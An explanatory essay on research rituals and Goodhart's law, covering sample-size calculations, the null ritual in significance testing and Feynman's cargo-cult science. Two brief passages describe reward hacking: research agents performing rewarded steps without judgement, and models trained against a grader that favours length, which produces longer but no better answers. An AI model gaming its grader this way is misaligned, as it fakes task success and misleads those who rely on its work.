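# Statistical rituals and checklist compliance: what happens when research is rewarded for its steps

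## What is a research ritual, and what has it to do with Goodhart's law?

A research ritual is a research step carried out in its prescribed form without the judgement or function that made it useful. A sample-size calculation, for example, is meant to settle, before a study starts, how many people to recruit. The South African pilot trial *Brief online negative affect focused functional imagery training (FIT)* tested a short psychological treatment on students with hazardous drinking habits. Time and resources limited the sample, and 50 people completed the study. The researchers then calculated that 50 people gave them a 99% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They were open about the order of events, and they had aimed for roughly the size of an earlier British study, which had 52 participants. But a calculation made after recruitment cannot settle how many people to recruit.

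Journal editors, funders and examiners often reward such steps because they can see whether a step is there long before anyone can tell whether the conclusion is right. The people who train AI research agents (language models that use tools to carry out multi-step research tasks) are tempted to do the same. Where nobody can check a conclusion, people and AI agents rewarded for the steps that good research contains can be expected to carry out those steps without the judgement that made them valuable.

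### The calculation forwards and backwards

A randomised trial assigns participants at random to a treatment or a comparison group, so any initial differences between the groups are due to chance. The researchers then usually test the null hypothesis that the treatment has no effect. The p value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis and the assumptions of the statistical model hold. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p value is below 5%, a habit the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer named the null ritual. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if that effect exists.

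A planned trial needs two more ingredients, which EUPATI's *Principles of Sample Size Calculation*, a guide for patients who take part in drug development, also defines: the smallest difference between the groups that the investigator considers plausible and clinically relevant, and the variability of the outcome. Call the difference δ and the standard deviation σ. For two equal groups, a 5% threshold and 80% power, a common approximation is

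n ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)² people per group.

If doctors would change their practice for an improvement of 0.4 standard deviations, the formula gives 100 people per group. A team that can recruit only 25 per group learns that it should find partners or drop the study. But the team can also run the formula backwards. It starts from 25, solves for δ, gets 0.8 standard deviations, and writes in its paper that it "expected" an effect of that size and therefore needed 25 people per group. The arithmetic is correct both times, and a reader who sees only the finished paragraph can't be sure which way the team worked.

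*Exposure to Public Open Spaces and Leisure-Time Physical Activity*, a study of adults in Brazilian primary care, used data from a larger project. Its researchers estimated after the fact that they needed 591 participants, and they had 615. They allowed a sampling error of four percentage points, as the larger project had done, so there is no reason to suspect that they chose that figure to suit their sample. But with a sampling error of three points, the same formula would have required more than 1,000 people. The calculation could not have changed the number of people in the data, whatever its result. A fairly good rough test for ritual in general is whether any possible result of the step would have changed what the researchers did or concluded.

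Medical researchers have worried about this for decades. The James Lind Library's *Recognition of the need for adequate numbers of observations in clinical trials* reports that growing numbers of journals require authors to justify their sample sizes, and that funders often ask for estimates in advance. It also lists warnings, from 1985 onwards, against demanding the "ritual" of power calculations. Critics objected because the inputs are so uncertain. When nobody knows inputs such as δ or σ well, an author has a lot of room to choose them.

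### Judging the steps or judging the result

Outcome evaluation means judging research by its result, such as whether the answer is correct, whether another laboratory reproduces the finding, or (a much weaker standard) whether the effect is statistically significant. Process evaluation means judging it by the steps the researchers took. Outcome evaluation suits software, because people can run it and see whether it works. But testing a claim that a drug taken in middle age prevents dementia may take decades, and a claim about what caused a past recession may never get a decisive test. A funder who has to decide this year whether to support such research has little to go on except how the applicants work.

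This is often sensible, because luck can lead a careful study to a wrong answer or a careless one to the right answer. The method of a single study may therefore be better evidence than its result, even when the result is known. But some aspects of the method are harder for an evaluator to check than others. In *Reporting of sample size calculation in randomised controlled trials*, Charles, Giraudeau and colleagues (2009) reviewed trials from six leading medical journals to examine how well the calculations were reported, whether they were accurate, and whether the assumptions behind them were relevant. An assistant with a checklist can see whether a paper includes a calculation. Checking its accuracy takes a statistician and all the inputs. Judging whether the assumptions were relevant takes someone who knows the disease, and a busy editor will be tempted to stop well before that.

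Sociologists have described the same retreat from results to procedures in other kinds of organisation. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, placed organisations along a continuum. At one end are those whose output customers can easily evaluate, and whose survival often depends on efficiency. At the other are schools, research and development units and government bureaucracies, which use ambiguous methods and produce things that are hard to appraise. People inside and outside these organisations call for rules that promote trust in the output. Meyer and Rowan remark that legal action cannot discredit a high school graduate as easily as a car, which customers can also inspect. A defence contractor may even be paid for following agreed procedures when its product does not work.

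Meyer and Rowan added that an organisation's place on the continuum depends on the nature of its product, but also on what people decide to count as the product and who they allow to inspect it. On their account, American schools once gave fairly specific training under strict tests of efficiency, and later provided vaguer services under certification criteria. Likewise, a research conclusion that seems impossible to check may only seem so because nobody has tried hard enough.

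### Goodhart's law and its relatives

Writing about monetary policy in the United Kingdom in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ..." When the authorities restrict one monetary instrument, people invent others, and the old relationship stops holding.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell reached a similar idea independently, arguably before Goodhart. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) developed a paper that he had presented in Hungary in May 1974. Campbell's law holds that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more the indicator attracts corruption and the more it tends to distort the process it is meant to monitor. The claim about distortion goes further than Goodhart did. It also bears most directly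 on process evaluation, where the indicator is part of the research, so corrupting it damages some of the research too.

The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which adapted an earlier formulation by Keith Hoskin. Strathern was writing about the audit of British universities. The more everyone expected students to earn an upper second-class degree, the worse that grade became at distinguishing between them. She also observed that the auditors were examining the universities' provision for education more than the education of the students, which is a form of process evaluation.

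### Four mechanisms, and which of them produce ritual

The slogan covers several failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separated them with a small formal model in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. A regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, so it accepts every case in which M reaches some threshold c. For a journal, each case is a submitted study, G is how far readers can rely on the study, and M might be the number of recommended steps it reports. A Goodhart effect occurs when selecting on M in this way makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse.

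Regressional Goodhart requires only noise. If M = G + noise, the cases with the highest M have, on average, both a high G and a lucky error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. In research, if an editor accepts only the studies with the largest estimated effects, replications will tend to find smaller ones, even though no author has changed how they work. If quality and noise are normally distributed with the same spread, a study that scores two points above the mean will be, on average, one point above the mean in quality. An editor who knows this can discount scores accordingly. The failure is usually mild, but its severity depends on the shape of the noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors only weaken the proxy, whereas errors with a sufficiently heavy tail (a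 power law thicker than that of the goal) make M and G negatively correlated among the top scores, so selecting more strictly on M yields worse cases. Regressional Goodhart is not ritual, because it comes from selecting among studies without anyone changing their conduct.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. Similarly, among ordinary economics papers, those with six robustness checks (repeat analyses under altered assumptions) may well be more careful than those with two. But a paper with sixty isn't necessarily more careful still, because somebody may have written a script to generate them. Extremal Goodhart can accompany ritual, particularly where a step becomes easy to repeat, but even a single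 empty sample-size calculation can be a ritual.

Causal Goodhart is the form of Goodhart's law closest to a research ritual. Suppose carefulness tends to make researchers both report sample-size calculations and produce reliable studies. A journal notices the correlation and makes the calculation compulsory. Every paper now contains one, but researchers are no more careful than before. Manheim and Garrabrant call the general case metric manipulation, an intervention that sets the metric without changing anything else. Their example is a teacher who raises students' marks without teaching them anything.

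The same mechanism can arise in machine learning. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and a grader, which may be a person or another model, scores them by deciding which steps or criteria earn credit. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical grader that has learned to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Training a model with that grader makes its answers longer but no better.

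Whether a compulsory step turns into ritual therefore depends on whether the step itself causes better research, which the correlation alone cannot show. If doing the calculation makes some researchers notice that their study is too small, the requirement improves research directly, and the journal is right to impose it. If the calculation was only ever a sign of care, requiring it improves nothing and makes it useless as a sign. Most steps probably fall somewhere between these cases, and finding out where takes evidence about each step.

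Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. In the standard example, which may be legend, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. Manheim and Garrabrant write the effect of such an incentive as a sum in which the agent's new goal is the old goal plus the regulator's metric. A researcher who wants to find something out, and now also wants the calculation to pass review, fits that description. If she picks δ so that the formula returns the 25 people she can afford, she is deliberately manipulating the measure. If she copies the calculation from her supervisor's last paper because papers have one, she is performing a ritual. The incentive has influenced her here too, but she isn't knowingly manipulating anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reserves the term adversarial for models that actively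 manipulate the grader. It describes its own models as too weak for that, and notes that its results might not hold for more capable ones.

### Ritual, gaming and fraud

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of how people come to perform steps for their own sake. In *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938), he observed that every social group pairs its goals with rules about which procedures for reaching them are allowed or required. Writing about bureaucrats in 1940, he described goal displacement, in which officials who learned to follow a rule because it served a purpose come to treat following it as the purpose. Researchers in management accounting have studied a close relative called surrogation, and both can happen without anyone lying. In surrogation, a manager asked to raise customer satisfaction starts to act as if the survey score were the satisfaction itself.

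Merton's account is about individual psychology, while Meyer and Rowan explained how a whole organisation can keep up procedures that have little to do with its work, through what they called decoupling. The organisation maintains the formal structure that outsiders expect, lets daily practice follow practical needs, and avoids inspections that would expose the gap between the two. Hospitals, in their phrase, "treat, not cure, patients", and try to ignore information about cure rates. Firms commission econometric analyses, which help to legitimate their plans even if nobody reads, understands or believes the analyses. A laboratory decouples in the same way when it satisfies the university with ethics forms, data-management plans and power calculations but chooses its experiments on other grounds.

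Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence and good faith generated by ceremony are "in noway fraudulent", and that ceremony may be the most reasonable way to get people to do their best under rules that do not fit the work. They declined to say whether decoupled organisations serve society worse overall. Their paper offers propositions and suggests studies to test them, so it shows how ritual could persist among honest people but not how common it is.

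Fraud, gaming and ritual can all produce the same published paragraph about sample size. Authors who falsely write that they fixed the sample size in advance have committed fraud or something close to it. Authors who computed it in advance but chose the expected effect to fit the budget, knowing they had no grounds for it, have gamed the requirement. Authors who filled in the customary effect size because that is how people write the section have performed a ritual. An investigator with access to emails and dated files can often catch the false statement and may find traces of the gaming. In the case of ritual, the records will match the paper, because the authors did everything they reported.

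## How did significance testing become a ritual?

*The Null Ritual* (Gigerenzer, Krauss and Vitouch, 2004) describes a psychology student it calls Pogo, who ran an experiment for his thesis and found that his two groups had exactly the same mean. He believed it would be unscientific just to say so, so he ran a significance test and reported that the means did not differ significantly. When two means are identical, the usual test can only give a p value of 1, so the test could not have changed anything he did or concluded. He was open about what he did, and he ran the test because he had learned that researchers always run one.

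Pogo was following the null ritual. Gigerenzer argues that no statistician ever proposed it, and that textbook writers in psychology and education assembled it from two rival theories. Ronald Fisher, a British biologist and statistician, developed one. Jerzy Neyman, a Polish mathematician, and Egon Pearson, a British statistician, developed the other together.

### The three procedures side by side

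The table follows the summaries of all three in *Mindless statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2004). Fisher changed his mind over the years, and his column describes his views in the 1950s.

| Step | Null ritual | Fisher | Neyman and Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | State a null hypothesis of no difference or no correlation. Leave the predictions of your own hypothesis unstated. | State a null hypothesis, which need not be zero. | State two hypotheses, H1 and H2. Before the experiment, choose the error rates α and β and the sample size by weighing costs and benefits. |
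| 2 | Reject the null at 5%, and if the result is significant, accept your own hypothesis. Report p < .05, p < .01 or p < .001, whichever the result reaches. | Report the exact p value. Don't use a fixed 5% level or talk of accepting and rejecting. | Depending on where the data fall, act as if H1 were true or as if H2 were true. |
| 3 | Always do this. | Do this only if you know very little about the problem. | Do this only if you face a choice between two such hypotheses and can weigh the costs of error. |

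Here α is the probability of rejecting H1 when it is true, and β is the probability of rejecting H2 when it is true. Power is 1 − β.

Fisher expected researchers to choose the null hypothesis. By "null" he meant a hypothesis to be nullified, such as a reduction of five cigarettes a day. *Statistical significance and its critics* (Mayo and Hand, 2022) describes a trial of AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine in which the null hypothesis was that the vaccine's efficacy did not exceed 30%. Choosing that null meant deciding how effective a vaccine must be to be of interest. A null of "no difference" requires no such decision, and outside randomised experiments it is often very easy to reject. The psychologist Paul Meehl predicted in 1978 that, in large non-experimental samples, a guess about the direction of a difference would lead to rejecting this null about half the time, because natural groups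 nearly always differ a little. Gigerenzer describes how Niels Waller tested the prediction using the answers of more than 81,000 people to a personality questionnaire. For each of 511 questions, a computer guessed at random whether men or women would score higher, and 46% of the guesses were statistically significant.

Under the ritual, researchers also don't have to state an alternative hypothesis, and without one they can't calculate power. The textbook writers had Fisher's authority for this, since he thought power belonged in industrial quality control. But leaving out the alternative can do harm even when researchers have one in mind. In 1978, Anderson and Cuneo asked whether children of five and six judge the area of rectangles by adding height and width or by multiplying them. They equated adding with the null hypothesis of no interaction between the two rectangles being rated, found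 no significant interaction, and concluded that the children add. Gigerenzer and colleagues worked out that, in this experiment, adding predicts parallel curves and multiplying predicts converging ones. The curves converged even more than multiplying predicted. But the children's ratings were so erratic that the tests had less than 10% power, meaning the experiment had less than a one in ten chance of favouring multiplication even if the children did multiply. Gigerenzer has a stake in this dispute, since the later experiments he cites in favour of multiplying were partly his own, but anyone can check the analysis by drawing the two sets of predicted curves and comparing them with the data.

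Neyman and Pearson expected researchers to choose the error levels α and β for each problem, and Fisher wrote in 1956 that no scientific worker uses the same level of significance in all circumstances. But in his influential 1935 book, *The Design of Experiments*, Fisher had called 5% a usual and convenient standard and described experimenters as prepared to ignore every result that missed it. Gigerenzer (2018) concedes in a note to *Statistical Rituals* that Fisher may have added to the confusion. That seems too mild, because the textbook writers took much of the second step from Fisher's early work, and he would have objected to it only in his later years.

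According to *Surrogate Science* (Gigerenzer, 2016), Fisher and Neyman agreed that scientific inference should not be mechanical, though they disagreed fiercely about much else. Pearson wrote in 1962 that he and Neyman had left a gap in their mathematics for personal judgement about which hypotheses to admit, what significance level to use and how large an effect has to be to matter. Researchers also have to judge whether a test's assumptions hold. The theory assumes random samples from a defined population, but most psychologists neither draw such samples nor define a population. Often a graph and some descriptive statistics would be enough without a test.

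### Eight millimetres or ten

Gigerenzer illustrates the Neyman–Pearson procedure with a manufacturer of metal plates for medical instruments. A mean diameter of 8 mm (H1) is ideal, and a mean of 10 mm (H2) is dangerous to patients. Every day she measures a sample of plates and decides whether to stop production. Stopping when the plates are fine is a false alarm, which costs some money. Continuing when they are too wide is a miss, which may injure patients and ruin the firm's reputation. She can therefore tolerate a false alarm on 10% of good days, but a miss on only 0.1% of bad days.

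By the definitions above, α is then 10% and β is 0.1%. Gigerenzer gives α as 0.1% and β as 10%. But he also writes that misses are the more serious error and that she must expect a false alarm on one good day in ten, which is consistent only if the figures are swapped.

The error rates determine how many plates she needs. On a normal curve, 10% of cases lie more than 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, and 0.1% lie more than 3.09 above it. If the diameters of single plates have a standard deviation of σ, she needs

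n = ((1.28 + 3.09) × σ / (10 − 8))² plates.

Suppose σ is 1 mm. The formula gives 4.8, so she measures five plates a day and stops production if their mean exceeds about 8.6 mm. With the error rates as Gigerenzer printed them, she would still need five plates, but she would stop only above about 9.4 mm, and dangerous plates would get through on nearly one in ten of the days when the machine is faulty. When she stops production, she acts as if the machine were faulty without having to believe that it is, because she has decided in advance which mistake she would rather make.

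Now suppose her successor performs the null ritual. He measures two plates a day because the factory has always measured two, tests the null hypothesis that the mean is 8 mm, and uses the 5% level. He will stop production for wide plates only if the mean of the two exceeds about 9.4 mm. On a day when the true mean is 10 mm, he will miss the fault about 19% of the time, which is nearly 200 times the rate the manufacturer would accept. He didn't choose that rate, and he can't calculate it because he never specified the 10 mm hypothesis.

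Few scientists can put a price on their errors, as the factory's quality controller can. Fisher thought research differed from quality control for this kind of reason, and Gigerenzer agrees that the Neyman–Pearson procedure fits many scientific problems badly. A scientist who finds that neither Fisher's theory nor Neyman and Pearson's fits a problem has still learned something about it, unlike the controller's successor.

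### How textbooks made one recipe out of two theories

The demand for a set procedure seems to have come partly from outside science. Gigerenzer (2022), in *We need to think more about how we conduct research*, draws on the work of Kurt Danziger, a historian of psychology. In the 1930s and 1940s, university administrators pressed American psychologists to show that their work was useful, especially in education, where there was money. Education officials wanted to know whether a new teaching method raised performance on average. Psychologists, who had mostly studied a few individuals closely, began to compare group averages and had to say whether the differences were real. Fisher's test seemed to answer that question without anyone's judgement, which suited administrators who could not judge the research themselves.

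In 1942 J. P. Guilford, a psychologist at the University of Southern California, published probably the most widely read of the new textbooks. After the Second World War, Neyman and Pearson's ideas also reached psychologists. A few textbooks taught both their theory and Fisher's. Most combined Fisher's single null hypothesis with Neyman and Pearson's yes-or-no decision and presented the result as statistics itself, without saying that Fisher disagreed with Neyman and Pearson. Guilford wrote in 1956 that power was "too difficult to discuss", and the 1965 edition of his book lists about 100 authors in its index, but not Neyman or Pearson.

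Hays's book originally had a chapter on Bayesian statistics, which can give the probability of a hypothesis, and a sentence mentioning the development from Fisher to Neyman and Pearson. Later editions contain neither. Gigerenzer and colleagues recount that Hays explained the change to Gigerenzer by saying that his publisher wanted a cookbook with a single recipe, and that many researchers cared only about getting their papers published. One man's explanation of his own conduct can't show why dozens of other authors also simplified their books. But Hays evidently knew that his simplified version was inadequate, and commercial pressure alone could have led him to contribute to the ritual.

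Significance tests spread through psychology within about fifteen years. Before 1940, few articles in the field reported one. Sterling (1959) found that more than 80% of articles in four leading journals did so in 1955 and 1956, and that almost all of those reported a significant effect. Gigerenzer (1993), in *The superego, the ego, and the id in statistical reasoning*, recalls that lecturers at the University of Munich presented null hypothesis tests as indispensable when he took his first psychology course in 1969. Yet Jean Piaget, Ivan Pavlov and B. F. Skinner had made their discoveries without them. By 1974 the American Psychological Association's manual was advising authors to treat the results section "like an income tax return" and to claim nothing for results that narrowly missed significance. The association deleted the passage in 1983.

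The merger also left researchers with three meanings for "level of significance". The term could mean a shared convention (early Fisher), an error rate fixed before the experiment (Neyman and Pearson), or the exact p value computed afterwards (late Fisher). Researchers mix all three meanings when they habitually report a computed p = .004 as "p < .01". They compute the value from the data, round it up to a conventional figure, and present that figure as though they had chosen it in advance.

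### What do researchers think a p value means?

In a study published in 1986, Oakes gave 70 British academic psychologists a significant result with a p value of .01 and six false statements about it. Sixty per cent marked as true the statement that a researcher who repeated the experiment many times would get a significant result 99% of the time. Gigerenzer calls this belief the replication delusion, and it would make repeating an experiment look pointless.

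Suppose a researcher's experiment has 50% power and gives a significant result. If the effect is real, 50% power means that an exact repetition will be significant half the time. If there is no effect, a repetition will be significant 5% of the time. Now suppose she runs 200 such experiments on different questions, and the effect exists in 100 of them. About 50 of the experiments with a real effect and 5 of those without one will be significant. If she repeats those 55 experiments, about 25 will be significant again, or 46%. She can't get that figure from any p value, because it depends on the power and on how many of her hypotheses were true.

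Gigerenzer combined Oakes's survey with later ones from several countries, covering 839 academic psychologists and 991 students. He reports that 20% of the academics who taught statistics or methodology held the replication delusion, as did 39% of the other academics and 66% of the students. In every survey that tested several misconceptions, most academics held at least one.

The headline figures for academics are more reliable than the one for students. Of the 991 students, 947 judged a statement about confidence intervals, which are ranges of plausible values for an average, rather than one about p values. They had to say whether a 95% interval means that the true mean would fall between those same two numbers in 95% of repetitions. It doesn't, but believing so is a different mistake from misreading a p value. Also, 755 of the students had never taken a course in inferential statistics,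 so they are unlikely to have learned the error by being taught the ritual. Only 44 students, who had passed two statistics courses, answered the question about p = .01, and 41% of them got it wrong. Among the academics, 118 answered the question about confidence intervals. Excluding them lowers the figure for academics who did not teach statistics only from 39% to about 35%.

Low response rates are a bigger problem in the data on academics. Of the 839 academics, 582 came from two surveys, one in Spain with a response rate of 10.3% and one in Italy and Chile with a rate of 7%. The other surveys did not report a rate. Gigerenzer suspects that people with better statistical training were more likely to reply, which would make the true figures worse. That is plausible, but nobody has checked it. The results also range widely, from 13% among Italian and Chilean psychologists outside methodology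 to 60% in Oakes's sample, so the pooled percentages depend a good deal on which countries were surveyed.

In a survey of American doctors training in obstetrics and gynaecology, 4,713 of the 4,961 doctors replied, so the results depend little on who chose to respond. Of those who replied, 46% said that the p value is the probability that the null hypothesis is correct, and 42% correctly said that it isn't. The survey tested a related misconception in a different profession, but its results make it hard to dismiss the psychologists' answers as an effect of who replied.

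### Do researchers play a game or believe in the procedure?

Gigerenzer compares two explanations for why researchers keep following the ritual. The first, the strategic-game hypothesis, is that researchers treat science as a game and do whatever gets them published. He takes this from Smaldino and McElreath's work on how academic incentives spread poor methods. The second, his own statistical-ritual hypothesis, is that researchers have internalised the procedure and sincerely believe in it. He accepts that the incentives are real but argues that they explain only part of the behaviour.

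He argues from the surveys that researchers must be more than cynics. Someone who tests only to please editors should still know, he reasons, that p = .01 does not promise a 99% chance of replication, and many researchers don't know it. This does count against the idea that researchers are well-informed schemers. But someone who tests to please editors needs to know only what editors reward, and can misunderstand p values without harm to himself. The surveys did not ask respondents why they ran tests or whether they would stop if journals lost interest. Better evidence on that point comes from an editor, Geoffrey Loftus, who in the 1990s asked authors to leave out routine p values and found that many insisted on keeping them.

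Gigerenzer's other main argument concerns power. Researchers who need significant results should design studies that are likely to produce them. In 1962, Jacob Cohen estimated that studies in one psychology journal had a median power of 46% to detect a medium-sized effect. When Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer examined a successor journal about 25 years later, the figure was 37%, and only 2 of 64 reports mentioned power. An analysis of 3,801 articles in psychology and cognitive neuroscience from 2011 to 2014 estimated it at 44%. All three figures are below the 50% chance of getting heads in a coin toss. Gigerenzer concludes that researchers were acting against their own interests because the ritual does not include power.

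Gigerenzer himself warns that the figures are less comparable than they look. Cohen later lowered his definition of a medium effect, which makes the same study appear weaker, so studies may have improved somewhat despite similar percentages decades apart. Still, it is hard to find any large improvement in the figures.

Low power is weaker evidence of sincere belief, because researchers can benefit from it. Suppose a laboratory has 400 volunteers and is looking for an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. One study with 200 people in each group has about a 51% chance of a significant result. Ten studies with 20 people in each group have only about a 9% chance each, but the chance that at least one succeeds is roughly 60%. If the effect does not exist, the single study will be significant 5% of the time, while at least one of the ten will be significant 40% of the time. A laboratory that publishes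 only its significant results is therefore more likely to have something to publish if it runs small studies, and this advantage is largest when the effect does not exist.

Researchers have other ways to make up for low power. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) surveyed 2,155 American psychologists. Among those given an incentive to answer honestly, 67% admitted that they had not reported everything they measured, and 58% that they had collected more data after checking whether their results were significant. Such practices let researchers get a significant result without the effort of running a large study.

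Gigerenzer concedes the point about many small studies, but he doubts that most researchers plan it that way, given how little they think about power. Another study gives him some support. In it, 89% of 214 authors overestimated the power of research designs, a mistake that someone choosing small studies strategically would have no reason to make. He adds that good experiences with small studies could reinforce the habit. A researcher runs small studies, some of them get published, and she runs more, without scheming or believing anything in particular about power. This may well be the most common case, though neither the surveys nor the power estimates can show it.

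His most interesting argument is that editors rewarded significance because they believed in it too, when they could have rewarded precise theories, low measurement error or successful replications. Some direct evidence comes from Arthur Melton, who edited the *Journal of Experimental Psychology*. In 1962 he told authors in print that he wanted results at the 1% level, and explained that the level of significance measured confidence that the results would be repeatable. That belief is the replication delusion, but authors could satisfy Melton's rule whether or not they shared it.

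In *Gigerenzer at the PSA*, her comments on a talk by Gigerenzer, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2016) doubts that social scientists really learn that research reduces to cookbook statistics. She asks whether in some fields doing surrogate science is simply enough to succeed. Replying under her post, Christian Hennig suggested that researchers have believed in significance tests in different ways. The pioneers probably understood the tests and used them well, while later researchers believed in them because their teachers did. Some never asked themselves whether they believed in them, because testing was just the thing to do.

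Gigerenzer (2023) later added another motive, which seems closer to self-interest than devotion. In *Can psychology learn from the natural sciences?*, he treats the null ritual as one of several practices that psychologists use to avoid building precise theories, which take effort and might be refuted. A researcher who tests only the hypothesis of "no difference" never has to say how large a difference her theory predicts, so nobody can show that her prediction was wrong.

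### Does misuse discredit the test?

Defenders of significance tests accept much of this history. Haig (2016), in *Tests of Statistical Significance Made Sound*, calls the procedure psychologists use an "indefensible amalgam" but still wants to rescue the tests. Mayo and Hand argue that the main criticisms come from misunderstanding and misuse, and that it is thoughtless to abandon a useful tool because people have used it badly.

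In Mayo and Hand's account, a significance test exists to stop researchers from mistaking random variation for a real effect. They propose, as a minimal requirement, that data support a claim only if it has passed a test that would probably have exposed any flaws in it. The study of children and rectangles does not meet this requirement because its tests, with power below 10%, would almost certainly have failed to reject the adding rule even if the children were multiplying. Mayo and Hand therefore reach the same verdict on such a study as Gigerenzer does, but by taking significance tests more seriously.

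They also quote Fisher against the replication delusion. He wrote that researchers need "not an isolated record, but a reliable method of procedure", and that they have demonstrated a phenomenon only when they can design an experiment that rarely fails to give a significant result. An experiment with 50% power misses a real effect half the time, so by Fisher's standard one significant result from it does not demonstrate the phenomenon.

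Mayo (2020), in *Significance Tests*, argues that the failed replications of recent years count in the tests' favour. Critics say that the tests make it too easy to find impressive effects, but significance becomes hard to obtain when researchers repeat a study with the features of the test fixed in advance. This suggests that the trouble lay in the freedom to keep trying, and it is a good argument against blaming the mathematics. It helps an editor less, because an editor usually sees the p value and not the attempts that came before it.

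Mayo denies that Fisher's theory and the Neyman–Pearson theory form an inconsistent hybrid, and thinks that Gigerenzer exaggerates the differences between them. She and Hand describe Neyman and Pearson as trying to put Fisher's tests on a more rigorous footing. She may be right, but the case against the ritual doesn't depend on it. Textbook writers who leave out the alternative hypothesis, the power and the choice of significance level are omitting things that even a sound combination of the two theories would need.

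The other disagreement is about thresholds. Gigerenzer wants editors to refuse manuscripts that call results "significant" or "not significant", because the label has become the goal. Mayo and Hand reply that a researcher who will not say in advance which results would count against her claim has not tested it, and that dropping thresholds would make it easier to dredge data for something to report. They cite a task force of the American Statistical Association, which concluded in 2021 that significance tests are important tools when "properly applied and interpreted". Mayo and Hand are right that researchers learn something from a properly applied test, but, as with sample-size calculations, an editor can see that a paper contains a test far more easily than whether it was applied properly. Hennig doubted that any method can avoid this problem. He expected Bayesian statistics to turn into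 recipes in the same way, and was wary of formalising scientific standards in general.

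## What did Feynman say was missing from cargo-cult science?

The physicist Richard Feynman (1974), in *Cargo Cult Science*, an address to graduating students at the California Institute of Technology, described South Sea islanders who had seen aircraft land with supplies during the Second World War. To bring the planes back, they made runways, lit fires along the sides, and sat a man in a wooden hut with pieces of wood on his head for headphones. "The form is perfect", Feynman said, but no planes landed. He thought much educational and psychological research similarly had the form of science but not its function.

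Feynman said cargo-cult science lacked a kind of scientific integrity, which he called "leaning over backwards", and he warned that supplying it would not be simple. He said researchers should report everything they think might make their result invalid, including other possible causes and how they ruled them out. They should also decide to publish a test of a theory whichever way it comes out. He contrasted this with an advertisement claiming that Wesson Oil doesn't soak through food. The claim was true, but no oil soaks through food at a certain temperature, and at another temperature they all do, including Wesson. Scientific integrity requires mentioning that, even though leaving it out of an advertisement isn't lying.

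Feynman's standard requires more than honesty. Pogo, the student who ran a significance test on two identical means, hid nothing, but he could not have reported what was wrong with his test because he had never asked what it was for. If a journal requires a paragraph on limitations, an author who has not looked for weaknesses in her own experiment will fill it with the limitations everybody lists.

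### The rats in the corridor

Feynman's most detailed example was a rat experiment that he attributed to a man named Young and dated to 1937. Young built a long corridor with a row of doors on one side, where the rats entered, and a row of doors on the other, where they found food. He hoped to teach the rats to choose the third door down from wherever they started, but they went straight to the door where they had found food the time before.

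The corridor was so uniform that the rats should not have been able to recognise that door. Young first suspected its appearance, so he painted the doors and matched their textures, but the rats could still tell which door it was. He then used chemicals to change the smell after each run, in case they were smelling the food, and covered the corridor, in case they were using the lights and the layout of the laboratory. They could still tell. Finally he found that they were going by the sound of the floor under them. The rats had to learn to go to the third door only after he set the corridor in sand. If he relaxed any of his precautions, they could tell again.

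So painting the doors was necessary, even though it had made no difference when Young first tried it. No one could have put sand on a list of good practices beforehand. An experienced psychologist might have listed matching doors, masked smells and a covered corridor. An experimenter who did all three would probably have satisfied a reviewer but still been wrong about what the rats were doing. Young found the last cue because he kept checking whether the rats could recognise the door. Other people could then add sand to their lists, but a laboratory with a different floor would still have to test whether sand was enough.

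Even a sensible precaution can introduce a new problem. *Feynman's Maze-Running Story*, an investigation into the anecdote's origins, describes a case from Nicholas Rawlins's laboratory at Oxford. Although rats see colour very poorly, the ones there seemed to be finding their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, when they were actually smelling the paint.

According to Feynman, later experimenters never cited Young or used his precautions, because his discovery was about how to study rats rather than about rats themselves. Feynman saw the same danger in physics. An experimenter at the National Accelerator Laboratory wanted to compare heavy hydrogen with light hydrogen, but had to take his light hydrogen data from someone else's experiment on different apparatus. He could not get accelerator time to repeat that measurement because it would not have produced a new result.

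### What is known about the experiment?

Nobody seems to have found the paper by Young. *Feynman's Maze-Running Story* reports a search through the work of Paul Thomas Young, a prominent animal psychologist, which found nothing like it. The story more likely comes from the University of Michigan, where John Shepard spent decades studying how rats learn mazes. In 1929 Shepard published a report of about a page on how rubber flooring and exchanged floor sections confused the rats. Quin Curtis, a graduate student working on the same problem, covered a concrete floor with an inch and a half of sand for his 1931 master's thesis, and his rats did much worse.

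The sand and the sound of the floor match Feynman's story closely, but the name is different and the date is slightly off, since Curtis finished his doctoral thesis in 1936. Curtis also used a maze built from repeated units. The investigation describes no single experiment that went through paint, chemicals, a cover and sand in turn, so that sequence rests on Feynman's account. Feynman lectured at Michigan in the late 1940s and could have heard about the work there, or read about it in a 1935 textbook.

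In any case, the documented research supports Feynman's point about lists. A psychologist named Hunter carefully machined a maze and washed it daily to remove cues of touch and smell, but animals without sight or whiskers still learned it. He suspected they were steering by a constant noise from one side of the room, so he built a maze with its choices stacked vertically. Shepard, working on other mazes, traced the cue to the rats' own footsteps. Curtis found that suspended mesh gave the rats even less help than sand did.

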